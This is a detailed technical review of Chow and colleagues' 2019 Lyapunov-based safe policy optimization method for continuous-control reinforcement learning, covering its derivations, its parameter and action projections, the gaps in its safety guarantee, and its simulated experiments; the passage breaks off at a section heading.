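# Lyapunov-based safe policy optimization for continuous control (Chow et al., 2019)

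## The safety problem and the Lyapunov constraint

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. A program called the agent tries actions, receives a cost for each, and adjusts its policy (its rule for choosing an action in each situation) until the total cost is low. The agent can safely try anything in a simulator, but on a physical robot a bad trial can break the machine or hurt someone nearby. Many of the bad trials come early in training, before the controller works well.

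In *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (2019), Chow, Nachum and colleagues proposed a way to train neural-network controllers while keeping an expected safety cost under a fixed limit, both during and after training. The method is for machines whose actions are continuous quantities, such as speeds and torques, whereas their 2018 method worked for agents with a finite list of actions. They released the preprint in January 2019 and presented the work that year at a workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Their revised version, *Safe Policy Learning for Continuous Control*, followed at the Conference on Robot Learning (CoRL) in 2020.

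### A limit on expected cost

The standard model for such problems is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. At each time step t the system is in a state x_t and the policy π picks an action a_t, possibly at random. The probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. Every step carries a task cost c(x, a), which the agent should keep low, and a separate constraint cost d(x), whose total must stay under a threshold d0. The problem is to find the policy that solves

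minimize C_π(x0) = E[ Σ γ^t c(x_t, a_t) ]  subject to  D_π(x0) = E[ Σ γ^t d(x_t) ] ≤ d0.

Here x0 is the starting state, E is the average over all the runs the policy might produce, and γ is a discount factor just below 1 that makes later costs count less.

A simple constraint cost is 1 in a hazardous region and 0 elsewhere, so d0 caps the average number of time steps the agent spends there. If the state also includes a bit that records whether the agent has already entered the region, the same kind of constraint can cap the probability of ever entering it. *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chow et al., 2018) works through both cases.

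"Safe" therefore has a weaker meaning here than in ordinary speech. A policy that does twice the permitted harm in half its runs and none in the other half still satisfies the constraint. Chow and colleagues note in a footnote to the CoRL version that control theorists usually use "safety" to mean a hard constraint that the system must always respect, which a CMDP does not have.

### Training methods, with and without the constraint

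Linear programming can solve a small CMDP exactly if the transition probabilities are known. For robots, these probabilities are unknown and there are many states, so researchers use reinforcement learning instead. Policy-gradient algorithms represent the policy as a neural network with parameters θ. They run the policy, use the recorded runs to estimate how a small change in each parameter would affect the expected cost, and adjust the parameters to reduce that cost.

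Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) trains two networks together. One, the critic, estimates Q(x, a), the total future cost of taking action a in state x and following the policy from then on. The other outputs a single action for each state, with no randomness, and is trained to lower the critic's estimate for that action. DDPG is off-policy, meaning the critic can learn from stored data that earlier policies produced, so it may need less new data. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is on-policy, meaning it learns only from data that the current policy has just gathered. The 2019 paper uses a form of PPO that penalizes the distance between the old and new action probabilities, which discourages large policy changes in one update.

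Neither algorithm involves the constraint cost. The easiest way to bring it in is the Lagrangian method, which gives the constraint cost a price λ and looks for a balance point of

min over θ, max over λ ≥ 0:  C_π(x0) + λ (D_π(x0) − d0).

In practice one runs DDPG or PPO on the combined cost c + λd, raising λ while the constraint cost is above d0 and lowering it when the constraint cost is below. Once λ has settled at the right value, the policy that minimizes the combined cost also respects the limit. Before then, λ may be too small, in which case an unsafe policy minimizes the combined cost and training moves toward it. The usual convergence proof requires λ to change on a slower time-scale than the policy, as Chow and colleagues set out in their appendix, so the policy has time to adopt whatever unsafe behaviour the wrong λ permits. Starting with a very high λ avoids some of this but makes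 the policy overly conservative.

Constrained policy optimization (CPO), which Achiam, Held, Tamar and Abbeel published in 2017, was the leading method that tried to keep the agent safe during training. At each update, it searches for the best new policy within a small trust region around the old one, subject to a linear approximation of the safety constraint. Chow and colleagues did not dispute CPO's safety record, but they objected that it is tied too closely to trust-region policy optimization, an on-policy algorithm, to combine easily with off-policy methods such as DDPG.

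### From whole runs to single steps

The 2018 paper borrows the Lyapunov function from control theory, an energy-like quantity that decreases as a stable system evolves. For example, we can show that a pendulum with friction comes to rest by checking that its energy keeps decreasing, without tracing its whole path. Chow and colleagues wanted a similar way to establish the safety of a whole run by checking single steps. Earlier researchers had designed Lyapunov functions for reinforcement learning by hand, whereas the 2018 method constructs one from a policy.

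It starts from a baseline policy πB that already meets the constraint, so D_πB(x0) ≤ d0. For any policy π and any function L of the state, define the operator

T_π[L](x) = d(x) + γ E_π[ L(x′) ],

where x′ is the next state. This is the constraint cost now plus the discounted average of L one step later. L counts as a Lyapunov function if it is never negative and satisfies

T_πB[L](x) ≤ L(x) in every state x,  and  L(x0) ≤ d0.

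One can read L(x) as the constraint cost set aside for the rest of the run from state x. The inequality then means that this reserve is at least the current cost plus the average reserve needed at the next step.

Now take some other policy π that satisfies the same inequality, T_π[L](x) ≤ L(x), in every state. The operator preserves order: a larger function going in gives a larger one coming out. So one may apply it to both sides, which gives T_π²[L] ≤ T_π[L] ≤ L, and then apply it again, as many times as one likes. After k applications the left-hand side is the expected constraint cost of the first k steps plus γ^k times the average of L at step k. As k grows, the second term shrinks to nothing and the first becomes D_π(x). Hence D_π(x) ≤ L(x) in every state, and at the start

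D_π(x0) ≤ L(x0) ≤ d0.

The new policy is safe, and nobody had to run it to find out.

### The per-step budget

Which L should one use? The obvious candidate is the baseline's own constraint value, D_πB(x), which satisfies the inequality exactly. It is a stingy choice. A new policy could then never take a riskier step than the baseline would, in any state, even if the baseline used only a fraction of the limit. So Chow and colleagues add an auxiliary cost ε(x) ≥ 0 to each step:

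L(x) = E_πB[ Σ γ^t ( d(x_t) + ε(x_t) ) ], for runs that start in x.

A larger ε admits more policies, but it also raises L(x0), which may not exceed d0. The 2018 method therefore looks for the largest auxiliary cost that fits, written ε̃, by linear programming. The literal solution is odd: it puts the entire allowance on the one state that the baseline visits least, because that is where a unit of ε adds least to L(x0). If one insists instead that ε̃ be the same in every state, the answer is

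ε̃ = (1 − γ) (d0 − D_πB(x0)).

The bracketed term is the slack, the part of the limit that the baseline leaves unused. A constant ε̃ at every step adds up, with discounting, to ε̃/(1 − γ), so this choice makes the total equal the slack. Without discounting, ε̃ is the slack divided by the expected number of steps in an episode.

The Lyapunov condition then takes a form that a learning algorithm can use. Let Q_L(x, a) be d(x) + ε̃(x) plus the discounted average of L after action a. Averaged over the baseline's actions, Q_L is just L(x). Averaged over the new policy's actions, it is T_π[L](x) + ε̃(x). Putting both into T_π[L](x) ≤ L(x) gives one constraint per state:

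E_π[ Q_L(x, a) ] − E_πB[ Q_L(x, a) ] ≤ ε̃(x).

The constraint allows the new policy to be riskier than the baseline by at most ε̃ at each state. When ε̃ is constant, Q_L differs from the baseline's expected future constraint cost only by a fixed amount, which cancels in the subtraction. The algorithm therefore needs only one additional network, a constraint critic, which estimates the future constraint cost of taking an action in a state.

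Suppose γ = 0.99, d0 = 10, and the baseline's expected constraint cost is 6. The slack is 4, so ε̃ = 0.01 × 4 = 0.04 per step, and L(x0) = 6 + 0.04/0.01 = 10, which equals the limit. (An undiscounted task with episodes of 100 steps on average gives the same ε̃.) Suppose also that in some state the baseline's action has an expected future constraint cost of 3.0, and a quicker but riskier action has 3.5. The difference of 0.5 far exceeds the 0.04 allowed per step, so the new policy can choose the riskier action at most 8% of the time (0.08 × 0.5 = 0.04).

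In Chow and colleagues' safe policy iteration algorithm, the new policy then becomes the baseline, and the calculation repeats with the remaining slack. A policy that uses the full 0.04 in every state reaches a constraint cost of 10, which leaves no slack for the next policy. After that, no update can add risk in one state in exchange for removing it in another, although the original CMDP allows this trade. This restriction comes from replacing one constraint on the whole run with many constraints on single states.

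### What the theory proves

For a CMDP with finitely many states and actions and known transition probabilities, Chow and colleagues prove that if one policy in the sequence meets the safety limit, the next one does too, and that the task cost never rises from one policy to the next. The baseline policy has to be safe, but it doesn't have to perform the task well.

Finding a safe baseline is a separate problem. If the constrained problem has a solution, the policy that minimizes the constraint cost is a safe baseline, but in an unknown environment the agent must also learn that policy. In the 2018 learning experiments, the agent started with a randomized baseline, and the claim is only that policies stayed safe after the algorithm had found a safe one.

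Optimality is much harder to get. For the set of permitted policies to contain an optimal policy π*, the 2018 theorem needs the baseline to be close to π* already. The measure of closeness is

ε*(x) = 2 D_max D_TV(x) / (1 − γ),

where D_max is the largest constraint cost of a single step and D_TV(x) is the total variation distance between the two policies in state x, that is, half the summed differences between their action probabilities. This is the discounted form, which Chow and colleagues give in 2019. Among other things, the assumption requires ε*(x) to be no larger than (1 − γ)(d0 − D_πB(x0)) in any state, which is the constant budget again. In the example above, with D_max = 1, that means 200 × D_TV ≤ 0.04, or D_TV ≤ 0.0002. The baseline may depart from the optimal choice of action about twice in ten thousand decisions.

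The condition does not get easier to meet as training nears its goal. Suppose the optimal policy π* uses up the whole limit, as one would expect wherever the constraint matters. The slack is then the difference in constraint cost between π* and the baseline. By the theory's bounds, this difference can be at most the largest ε*(x) divided by (1 − γ), and the assumption requires a slack at least that large. So in the cases of most interest, the optimality theorem covers almost nothing except a baseline that is already optimal. Chow and colleagues state that their algorithms have no optimality guarantee but report that they often come close to optimal in practice.

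Neural networks also weaken the safety result, because the proof needs exact values of Q_L and a trained critic only estimates them. Chow and colleagues promise interaction "only through safe policies" in the 2019 abstract, and accordingly soften this to "near-safe" policies in the CoRL abstract. In the body of the CoRL version, they concede that their algorithms have no provable safety guarantee because approximation error is not taken into account.

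### The reviewers' objections

*A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2018) appeared at NIPS, now called NeurIPS, and its reviews are public. All three reviewers supported the paper but had doubts about its assumptions or its practicality.

One reviewer pointed out that nobody can check computationally whether the baseline is close to optimal. In the final text of *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Chow, Nachum and colleagues agree that verifying this is "still challenging", because it requires a good estimate of the baseline's distance from an unknown optimal policy. This response mostly concedes the objection, but the objection does not affect the safety proof.

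The 2018 theory has no discount factor and assumes that every policy reaches the end of an episode within some fixed number of steps. In a sharper objection, the second reviewer called this assumption "very restrictive" because an agent that can return to a state might do so any number of times, so a fixed bound rules out loops. The experiments did not seem to satisfy the assumption, since they use a grid where the agent can step back to where it was. Chow and colleagues replied that the assumption is standard for problems of this kind, that most training runs have a time-out anyway, and that a discount factor can replace the assumption. The time-out argument works if the state includes the elapsed time, since no state can then recur. The discount factor is the cleaner fix, and the 2019 theory uses it throughout.

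The reviewers also worried about computation and scale. The main test was a 25-by-25 grid on which a vehicle had to reach a goal while driving over obstacles no more than a set number of times on average. For a 60-by-60 grid, Chow and colleagues report that each iteration over all states took about 25 seconds, compared with more than 9,500 seconds for the exact linear program. But both of their algorithms need many iterations. Safe policy iteration took 60, or about 1,500 seconds in total, and the related safe value iteration took about 200, or 5,000 seconds. They are roughly six and two times faster than the exact solution, but still slow for a problem with 3,600 states.

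The published pseudo-code estimates Q_L with networks trained on sampled transitions and uses no model of the environment. The first reviewer therefore seems mistaken in concluding, after the rebuttal, that even the learning algorithms need a known model to update the policy.

### Why continuous actions break the method

When the set of actions is finite, the policy update in each state is a small linear program that chooses a probability for each action to minimize the expected task cost, subject to the Lyapunov constraint. When there are too many states to solve the program in every one, the 2018 algorithms solve it for a batch of sampled states and then train a network to imitate the solutions.

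A robot arm or a wheeled base has no such list. Cutting each action dimension into ten levels gives a hundred million combinations for a machine with eight joints. If one keeps the actions continuous, the sum over actions in the constraint becomes an integral,

∫ Q_L(x, a) ( π(a|x) − πB(a|x) ) da ≤ ε̃(x)  for every state x,

and when Q_L is a neural network this integral seldom has a closed form. Finding the best action is now an optimization problem in its own right, too. And since the state of a robot is also continuous, there are infinitely many of these constraints, each with its own integral.

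In the appendix to the 2018 paper, Chow and colleagues partly solve this problem by approximating both Q and Q_L with quadratic functions of the action, which makes the resulting policy a Gaussian distribution over actions. But the formula still contains a multiplier that the algorithm must compute in each state by integrating numerically over the action space. In 2019 they stopped solving for the policy state by state and used DDPG or PPO to compute policy updates instead. They enforced the Lyapunov constraint either by restricting the update of the network's parameters or by correcting each action before the robot took it.

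## Two ways to enforce the constraint: on parameters and on actions

### One training iteration

Both approaches share a training loop. The current policy network, with parameters θB, serves as the baseline πB. The agent runs it N times from the starting state and records the states, actions, task costs and constraint costs. It then uses this data to fit a critic Q(x, a), which estimates future task cost, and the constraint critic Q_D(x, a), which estimates future constraint cost. The DDPG version trains each critic so that its estimate for a step equals the cost of that step plus the discounted estimate for the next one. The PPO version uses generalized advantage estimation, a standard method that estimates from recent runs how much better or worse an action was than the policy's average.

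The algorithm also uses the constraint critic's estimate at the starting state in place of D_πB(x0) to compute the constant per-step budget ε̃. It then changes the policy to lower the task cost and projects the result back to satisfy the Lyapunov constraint.

### Projecting the parameters

θ-projection, the basis of the algorithms SDDPG and SPPO, constrains the parameter change Δ = θ − θB. Ideally, Δ would minimize the new policy's task cost subject to the Lyapunov constraint in every state. Chow and colleagues approximate the cost and the constraint around θB, because neither can be computed exactly for a policy that has not yet run.

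For the task cost they use its slope u, the gradient of the average critic value over the states that the baseline visits. A slope is reliable only nearby, so they add PPO's penalty on large policy changes, which uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence as its measure of distance. The divergence and its gradient are both zero at Δ = 0, so the leading term is quadratic, with a matrix H of second derivatives. Each state's constraint also becomes linear, with v(x) as the gradient of E_π[Q_L(x, a)]. The update then solves

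minimize over Δ:  uᵀΔ + (β/2) ΔᵀHΔ  subject to  v(x)ᵀΔ ≤ ε̃(x) in every state x.

The weight β sets the strength of the penalty. The theory gives a value of β for which the approximate task cost is an upper bound on the true task cost, but in practice people tune β by hand.

There are still infinitely many constraints. One could keep only the constraint for the worst state, which loses nothing, but a maximum over states is not differentiable and can make training unstable. Chow and colleagues instead average over M sampled states, as trust-region policy optimization does with its own limit on the KL divergence. With a constant budget, only one inequality remains:

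v̄ᵀΔ ≤ ε̃,  where v̄ is the average of v(x) over the samples.

This problem has an explicit solution:

Δ = −(1/β) H⁻¹ (u + λ v̄),  λ = [ (−βε̃ − uᵀH⁻¹v̄) / (v̄ᵀH⁻¹v̄) ]₊.

[z]₊ means z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Like a step of the Lagrangian method, this step lowers task cost plus λ times constraint cost. However, the algorithm calculates λ from scratch at each update, using the current slopes and the remaining budget, so λ does not lag behind changes in the policy. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) stress the same difference between CPO and Lagrangian training in *Constrained Policy Optimization*.

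The published pseudo-code differs from this derivation in two places. The DDPG version uses the same λ but takes a plain gradient step without H⁻¹, so the step need not satisfy even the linearized inequality. In both versions of the paper, the pseudo-code for θ-projection also ends with the action correction that belongs to a-projection. The main text doesn't describe this correction, so it is probably a copying error. But if the experimental code included it, SDDPG and SPPO combined the two approaches.

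### The link to CPO

With the constant budget, Q_L and Q_D differ by a fixed amount, so v̄ is also the average gradient of the constraint critic. Substituting ε̃ = (1 − γ)(d0 − D_πB(x0)) and dividing by (1 − γ) turns the averaged constraint into

D_πB(x0) + v̄ᵀΔ / (1 − γ) ≤ d0.

This is the same constraint that CPO uses. Achiam and colleagues start from the old policy's constraint cost, add a linear estimate of the change, and require the sum to stay under the limit. They write the estimate with advantages, A_D(x, a) = Q_D(x, a) − D_πB(x), but the subtracted term does not depend on the new policy, so it drops out of the gradient.

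CPO and SPPO still differ in two ways. CPO keeps the KL divergence within a fixed radius, whereas SPPO penalizes it. CPO also uses a line search to shorten the proposed step until the constraint holds when re-estimated from the recorded runs. Chow and colleagues therefore describe CPO without the line search as a special case of their on-policy θ-projection.

After the averaging and the choice of a constant budget, SPPO retains nothing specific to Lyapunov functions. Any improvement the Lyapunov approach makes on CPO must therefore come from the off-policy version or from correcting actions.

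### What the average gives up

An identity that Achiam and colleagues take from earlier work shows what the averaging costs. For the constraint cost it reads

D_π(x0) − D_πB(x0) = E[ A_D(x, a) ] / (1 − γ),

where the average runs over the states that the new policy π visits, with later visits discounted, and over the actions it takes there. Suppose the average of A_D over the new policy's actions is at most ε̃ in every state. Then the right-hand side is at most ε̃/(1 − γ), which equals the slack d0 − D_πB(x0), and the new policy is safe wherever it goes.

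The averaged constraint uses the states that the old policy visited. *Constrained Policy Optimization* and its successors use these in place of the new policy's states because the data already exist. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the resulting estimates as first-order approximations, which match the true quantities in value and slope at the old policy but not necessarily further away.

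The earlier example had γ = 0.99, a limit of 10, a baseline cost of 6 and ε̃ = 0.04. Suppose it describes a warehouse robot that spends 1% of its time near a loading dock and drives slowly there. An update makes it drive fast near the dock, which adds 3.0 to the expected future constraint cost each time and changes nothing else about its risk. The average over the old policy's states is 0.01 × 3.0 = 0.03, within the budget. But suppose the update also moves the robot to a route that keeps it near the dock for 10% of the time. The constraint critic assigns no added risk to the route, because it estimates costs under the baseline's slow driving. Either change would be safe alone, but together they raise the true average to 0.3 and the constraint cost by 0.3/0.01 = 30, to 36.

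The KL penalty makes so large a shift unlikely in a single update. Achiam and colleagues also prove a bound on the damage: if the update solves CPO's problem exactly within a trust region of radius ρ, the new policy's constraint cost is at most

d0 + √(2ρ) γ A_max / (1 − γ)²,

where A_max is the largest change in expected constraint cost, up or down, that the new action choices cause in any one state. For γ = 0.99 and ρ = 0.01, the second term is about 1,400 × A_max. If A_max is only 0.1, the bound allows an excess of 140, although a policy that incurs a cost of 1 at every step forever accumulates just 100. The bound is a worst case, and it says little about long tasks. Achiam and colleagues had a stricter update that provably respects the limit, but they set it aside because its steps would be too small when γ is close to 1.

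Averaging has a benefit too: it restores the trade of risk between states that the state-by-state constraint rules out.

### Correcting the action

Chow and colleagues call it counter-intuitive to replace one constraint on the whole run with infinitely many constraints on a parameter update. In a-projection, they leave the update unconstrained and apply the constraint only in the robot's current state. The a-projection algorithms are SDDPG-a and SPPO-a, which they call "modular".

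Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) introduced the mechanism in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* for physical limits that a system must respect at every step, such as temperature limits in a data center. They trained a network to predict how the next reading depends on the action, assuming that the dependence is linear. A safety layer after the policy network replaces any action predicted to break a limit with the nearest action predicted to respect the limits. For each task, they trained the prediction network once, on 1,000 episodes of random actions, before reinforcement learning began.

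Dalal and colleagues acknowledged that this might not work in general, because an action can have consequences many steps later. They confined themselves to systems where adjusting one or a few actions is enough to avoid a violation. The Lyapunov constraint removes that restriction. For a deterministic policy it reads

Q_L(x, a) − Q_L(x, πB(x)) ≤ ε̃(x),

which involves only the current state and action, just as a single-step limit does. But Q_L includes the constraint cost of the rest of the run, so the same kind of layer can now control a cumulative cost. In exchange, a hard limit at every step becomes a limit on an expected total. The model also needs continual retraining, because future cost depends on the policy in a way that the next temperature reading does not.

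To make the calculation easy, Chow and colleagues again use a linear approximation. Let g be the gradient of the constraint critic with respect to the action, taken at the baseline's action. The layer solves

minimize over a:  ½ ‖a − πθ‖²  subject to  gᵀ(a − πB) ≤ ε̃,

where πθ is the action that the network proposes in the current state. If πθ satisfies the constraint, the layer passes it on unchanged. Otherwise the best action lies on the boundary. Adding λ times the constraint to the objective and setting the derivative to zero gives a − πθ + λg = 0, so a = πθ − λg. Putting this into gᵀ(a − πB) = ε̃ and solving for λ gives the closed form

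a = πθ − λ*g,  λ* = [ (gᵀ(πθ − πB) − ε̃) / gᵀg ]₊.

Suppose πB = (0, 0), πθ = (1, 0.5), g = (2, 1) and ε̃ = 0.04. The proposed action would add an estimated 2 × 1 + 1 × 0.5 = 2.5 to the future constraint cost. Hence λ* = (2.5 − 0.04)/5 = 0.492, and the corrected action is (1 − 0.984, 0.5 − 0.492) = (0.016, 0.008), which adds an estimated 0.04. The layer cancels almost the whole move because the proposed action is parallel to g, the direction in which the estimated cost rises fastest. It would leave the action (−0.5, 1) unchanged, since 2 × (−0.5) + 1 × 1 = 0.

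Proposition 1 in the 2019 text has a plus sign in this formula, a = πθ + λ*g. In the example, the plus sign would produce the action (1.984, 0.992) and raise the estimated added cost from 2.5 to 4.96. Dalal and colleagues' original formula and the CoRL version both have a minus sign, so the plus is almost certainly a misprint.

The CoRL version also adds a mixing weight η between 0 and 1, which pulls the action toward the baseline:

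a = (1 − η)πθ + ηπB − λ*g,

with (1 − η)gᵀ(πθ − πB) in place of gᵀ(πθ − πB) in the formula for λ*. The linear approximation holds only near the baseline's action, and nothing in the 2019 layer keeps the action there. The harmless-looking (−0.5, 1) passes through that layer at any length, even if the true risk curves upward in that direction. With η = 0.5, the layer halves it.

The closed form works when at most one constraint is active at a time. Otherwise, Chow and colleagues suggest a network layer that solves the small quadratic program numerically.

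Chow et al. also say that a-projection often makes less conservative updates than θ-projection. Approximation errors aside, a policy that stays within ε̃ in every state also stays within it on average, so a-projection allows fewer policies, and its constraint can't be the reason for the less conservative updates. Their other explanation, that training through the layer gives smoother gradients, is more plausible.

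### The claimed advantages over CPO

One of the two main advantages Chow and colleagues claim is the use of off-policy data, but in the pseudo-code only the critics use it. Each iteration still begins with new runs of the current policy, and θ-projection uses those runs to estimate the policy's average constraint.

The other advantage of enforcing the constraint on actions is end-to-end training, in which gradients flow through the whole calculation from cost to parameters. CPO's line search and its iterative method for handling H⁻¹ prevent this. The safety layer consists of a few arithmetic operations and is differentiable almost everywhere, so one can treat it as part of the policy network and train the whole network with ordinary DDPG or PPO. Chow and colleagues claimed this advantage for all their algorithms in 2019, but they limited it to a-projection in the CoRL version.

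Unlike this description, the pseudo-code for a-projection first updates the policy using only the task critic and then corrects the actions in a separate step. It also uses the latest network as the next baseline but doesn't specify whether that baseline includes the correction. Strictly, it should, because only the corrected policy has passed the safety test. But each corrected policy depends on the baseline before it, so an exact implementation would have to keep every earlier network.

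### Where the guarantee leaks

The constraint critic has to be very accurate. If it estimates the baseline's constraint cost as 5 when the true value is 6, the budget becomes 0.05 instead of 0.04, and a policy that uses the whole budget reaches a cost of 6 + 0.05/0.01 = 11, over the limit of 10. Errors in comparing actions matter even more. By the identity above, if the critic underestimates the added cost of the new actions by 0.01 in every state, the total is off by 0.01/0.01 = 1. An error of 0.01 is only a third of one percent of the future costs when they are around 3, as in the earlier example.

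Linearization can allow unsafe actions even when the critic is perfect. The safest possible baseline policy minimizes the constraint cost, so in each state the constraint critic's slope at the policy's action is zero (unless the action is at the edge of its permitted range). With g = 0, the linear constraint becomes 0 ≤ ε̃ and allows every action. If the true added cost is 2a² for a one-dimensional action a, then a = 1 adds 2, fifty times the budget of 0.04, but the 2019 layer still allows it. In θ-projection, v(x) also becomes zero, and only the KL penalty and the learning rate still limit how far the policy moves.

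Both algorithms also require a feasible starting policy, and a newly initialized network may not be feasible. If the baseline exceeds the limit, the formula for ε̃ gives a negative number, so every action must be safer than the baseline's. This requires a very large correction where g is close to zero, and no action satisfies the constraint where g is exactly zero.

Random policies raise a further difficulty. In 2019 Chow and colleagues wrote that one could handle a Gaussian policy by projecting both its mean and its standard deviation. In the CoRL version they leave policies with a learned variance to future work and say their experiments used a fixed variance, although the appendix still describes a network for the log-variance. A fixed variance makes the problem easier because the noise adds about the same risk to the old and new policies, so it largely cancels in the subtraction. If the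 variance can grow, the policy can become riskier even when its mean doesn't change.

### Safeguards and a weaker claim

Chow and colleagues offer two remedies. When a policy turns out to exceed the limit, a safeguard update ignores the task and simply lowers the constraint cost:

θ_new = θ − α_sg ∇θ D_πθ(x0).

A safeguard learning rate α_sg much larger than the normal one brings the policy back to safety quickly but may make it overly cautious. The safeguard comes from CPO, which has a similar recovery step with a fixed trust-region size and a line search. It can only help after training has produced an unsafe policy. In their experiments, Chow and colleagues switched the safeguard on or off as part of tuning each algorithm.

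The other remedy tightens the limit in advance, replacing d0 with d0(1 − δ), where δ is a safety margin between 0 and 1. In the running example, δ = 0.1 lowers the target from 10 to 9 and the budget from 0.04 to 0.03. Lowering the target by 1 is just enough to offset the critic error of 0.01 per step described above.

Achiam and colleagues tightened the constraint in a more elaborate way. They increased the constraint cost by the predicted probability of entering an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps, and found that this compensated for almost all of CPO's approximation error. Chow and colleagues object that such a term requires knowledge of the environment and complicates the algorithm. The objection is only partly fair, because Achiam and colleagues learned the predictor during training.

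In the 2019 abstract, Chow and colleagues describe their algorithms as "guaranteeing near-constraint satisfaction for every policy update". The CoRL abstract replaces "guaranteeing" with "enforcing", which fits their concession that the method has no provable safety guarantee. They say the same of CPO, which is true of CPO as implemented in practice. However, Achiam and colleagues proved a bound on how far an exact CPO update could exceed the constraint, whereas Chow and colleagues give no bound for "near-constraint satisfaction". In the CoRL introduction, they still say that both projections guarantee safety at every update if there is no function approximation error. Even with that condition, the claim is too strong, because the averaged constraint and the linearized safety layer can both admit an unsafe policy when the critics are exact.

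## The experiments in simulation and on a real robot

The method has no formal safety guarantee once neural networks estimate the costs, so the case for it depends on whether agents stay under the cost limit in practice. Chow and colleagues tested it on four simulated tasks, a simulated indoor robot, and a real robot. The 2019 and CoRL versions contain the same experiments, but some conclusions are worded differently.

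### The simulated tasks

All four tasks run in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The Circle and Gather tasks come, with changes, from Achiam and colleagues' work on CPO.

| Task | Constraint cost | Episode length | Limit d0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah-Safe | 1 for each step at a speed above 1 | 200 steps | 50 |
| Point-Circle | 1 for each step outside the strip −2.5 ≤ x ≤ 2.5 | 65 steps | 7 |
| Point-Gather | 1 for each bomb hit | 15 steps | 4 with DDPG, 2 with PPO |
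| Ant-Gather | 1 for each bomb hit | up to 500 steps | 10 with DDPG, 5 with PPO |

HalfCheetah is a two-legged runner that earns reward for speed, so the speed limit conflicts directly with its task. The limit is meant to make it run smoothly, and Chow and colleagues report that in their videos it runs more slowly and much more smoothly under their method than under PPO or the Lagrangian method. However, the constraint doesn't require smooth running. It counts the steps above the limit but not the size of the excess, so a policy that sprints for 50 steps and trots for the other 150 also satisfies it.

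In Point-Circle, a point mass starts at the center of a circle of radius 15 and earns the most reward by moving counter-clockwise along the circle. Only about 10% of the circle lies inside the permitted strip, so an agent circling at constant speed would be outside the strip on about 90% of steps, while the limit allows about 11%.

In the Gather tasks, the agent collects apples, worth 10 points each, among bombs. There are 2 apples and 8 bombs for the point mass, and 8 of each for the four-legged "ant". According to the appendix, a bomb deducts 10 points in Point-Gather and 20 in Ant-Gather, on top of its constraint cost, and the ant loses 20 points if it falls over.

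The Gather limits are loose. A Point-Gather agent trained with DDPG can hit half the bombs in every episode and still count as safe. Achiam and colleagues allowed an average of 0.1 bombs per episode in Point-Gather and 0.2 in Ant-Gather. In Ant-Gather, the DDPG limit of 10 is higher than the number of bombs, so no agent could exceed it if the description is right.

The plotted rewards don't fit the description either. The two apples are worth 20 points in total, so a Point-Gather agent that hits more than two bombs on average must have a negative total reward. Chow and colleagues write that the unconstrained agents violate the constraints, yet the reward axis in both Point-Gather plots runs from 0 to 14. Perhaps the plots leave out the bomb penalty, or the constraint cost counts something other than single bombs. Whether the agents were trained with the penalty affects how hard the test was,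 because an unconstrained agent that loses points for bombs already has a reason to avoid them.

### How the comparison worked

For each task, Chow and colleagues ran one set of experiments with DDPG and one with PPO. Each set compared the unconstrained algorithm, its Lagrangian version, θ-projection and a-projection. They trained each algorithm with ten random seeds and plotted the average reward and constraint cost over time, with a band of one standard deviation. The DDPG plots cover 30,000 to 50,000 episodes and the PPO plots 90,000 to 100,000. They gave no tables of final results, so readers must judge the size of any difference by eye.

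Chow and colleagues chose the settings for each algorithm by grid search, trying many combinations and keeping the best one, judged by reward "plus certain degree of constraint satisfaction". They do not say how they weighed the two. The search covered the learning rates, the batch size, the weight of the KL penalty, the use of natural gradients (the H⁻¹ in the update formula) and the safeguard update. For the Lagrangian method, it also covered the starting value of λ, to which that method is sensitive.

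Tuning every algorithm in this way makes the comparison fairer, but it is awkward for a method meant to make training safe. Each combination in the search needs its own training run, and a poor combination may produce unsafe policies, which would do damage on a physical robot. The published curves therefore show how safe training is once the right settings are known.

### Reward and constraint violations

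In general, the unconstrained agents exceeded the limits and the Lagrangian agents fluctuated around them. Chow and colleagues report that the Lyapunov agents "quickly stabilize the constraint cost below the threshold". That wording leaves room for violations at the start of training, when a real robot would be most at risk. Individual training runs can also exceed the limit even when the average is below it.

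The task-by-task account in the appendix is more mixed. With DDPG, the Lagrangian method earned much less reward than at least one of the two Lyapunov methods on HalfCheetah-Safe, Point-Gather and Ant-Gather. With PPO on the same tasks, it violated the constraint during training, while the Lyapunov methods did not. The stated advantage is therefore higher reward with DDPG and better safety with PPO. The DDPG comparison also slightly favors the Lyapunov approach, because it tests two Lyapunov methods against one Lagrangian method.

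Point-Circle is the exception. With DDPG, the Lagrangian method earned far more reward than either Lyapunov method but violated the constraint more often. With PPO, it roughly matched them on both measures. Chow and colleagues conclude that the experiments clearly show their algorithms are effective compared with the Lagrangian method. Six of the eight results support this conclusion, but it is hard to say how strongly without numbers.

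In many cases, a-projection learned faster than θ-projection and had fewer violations. Chow and colleagues take this as support for their hypothesis that a-projection makes less conservative updates and gives smoother gradients. Less conservative updates could explain the faster learning, but one would expect them to cause more violations. a-projection is more likely safer because it applies the constraint in every state and not just on average.

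### The evidence on data efficiency

Chow and colleagues support their claim of better data efficiency than CPO by pointing out that the DDPG-based agents tended to learn faster than the PPO-based ones on every task except Point-Circle. The PPO-based agents were better at respecting the constraints. In the 2019 version, Chow and colleagues wrote that the faster learning was "potentially" due to off-policy data, but they dropped "potentially" in the CoRL version without adding an experiment that isolates the cause.

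In both Gather tasks, the DDPG agents also had twice the limit of the PPO agents, and an agent that is allowed to hit more bombs can go for the apples more directly. HalfCheetah-Safe is therefore the only task where DDPG learned faster under the same limit. Even there, DDPG and PPO differ in many ways besides the reuse of data. A cleaner test would train the same off-policy algorithm with and without its stored data, and count the episodes it needs to reach a given reward under a given limit.

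Chow and colleagues suggest that reusing data also makes the constraint harder to satisfy with DDPG. The stored data come from earlier policies, which visited different states and took different actions from the current one, a mismatch called covariate shift. If they are right, using less data with their method means less control over risk, and the looser DDPG limits in the Gather tasks may be a sign of that.

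### The stand-in for CPO

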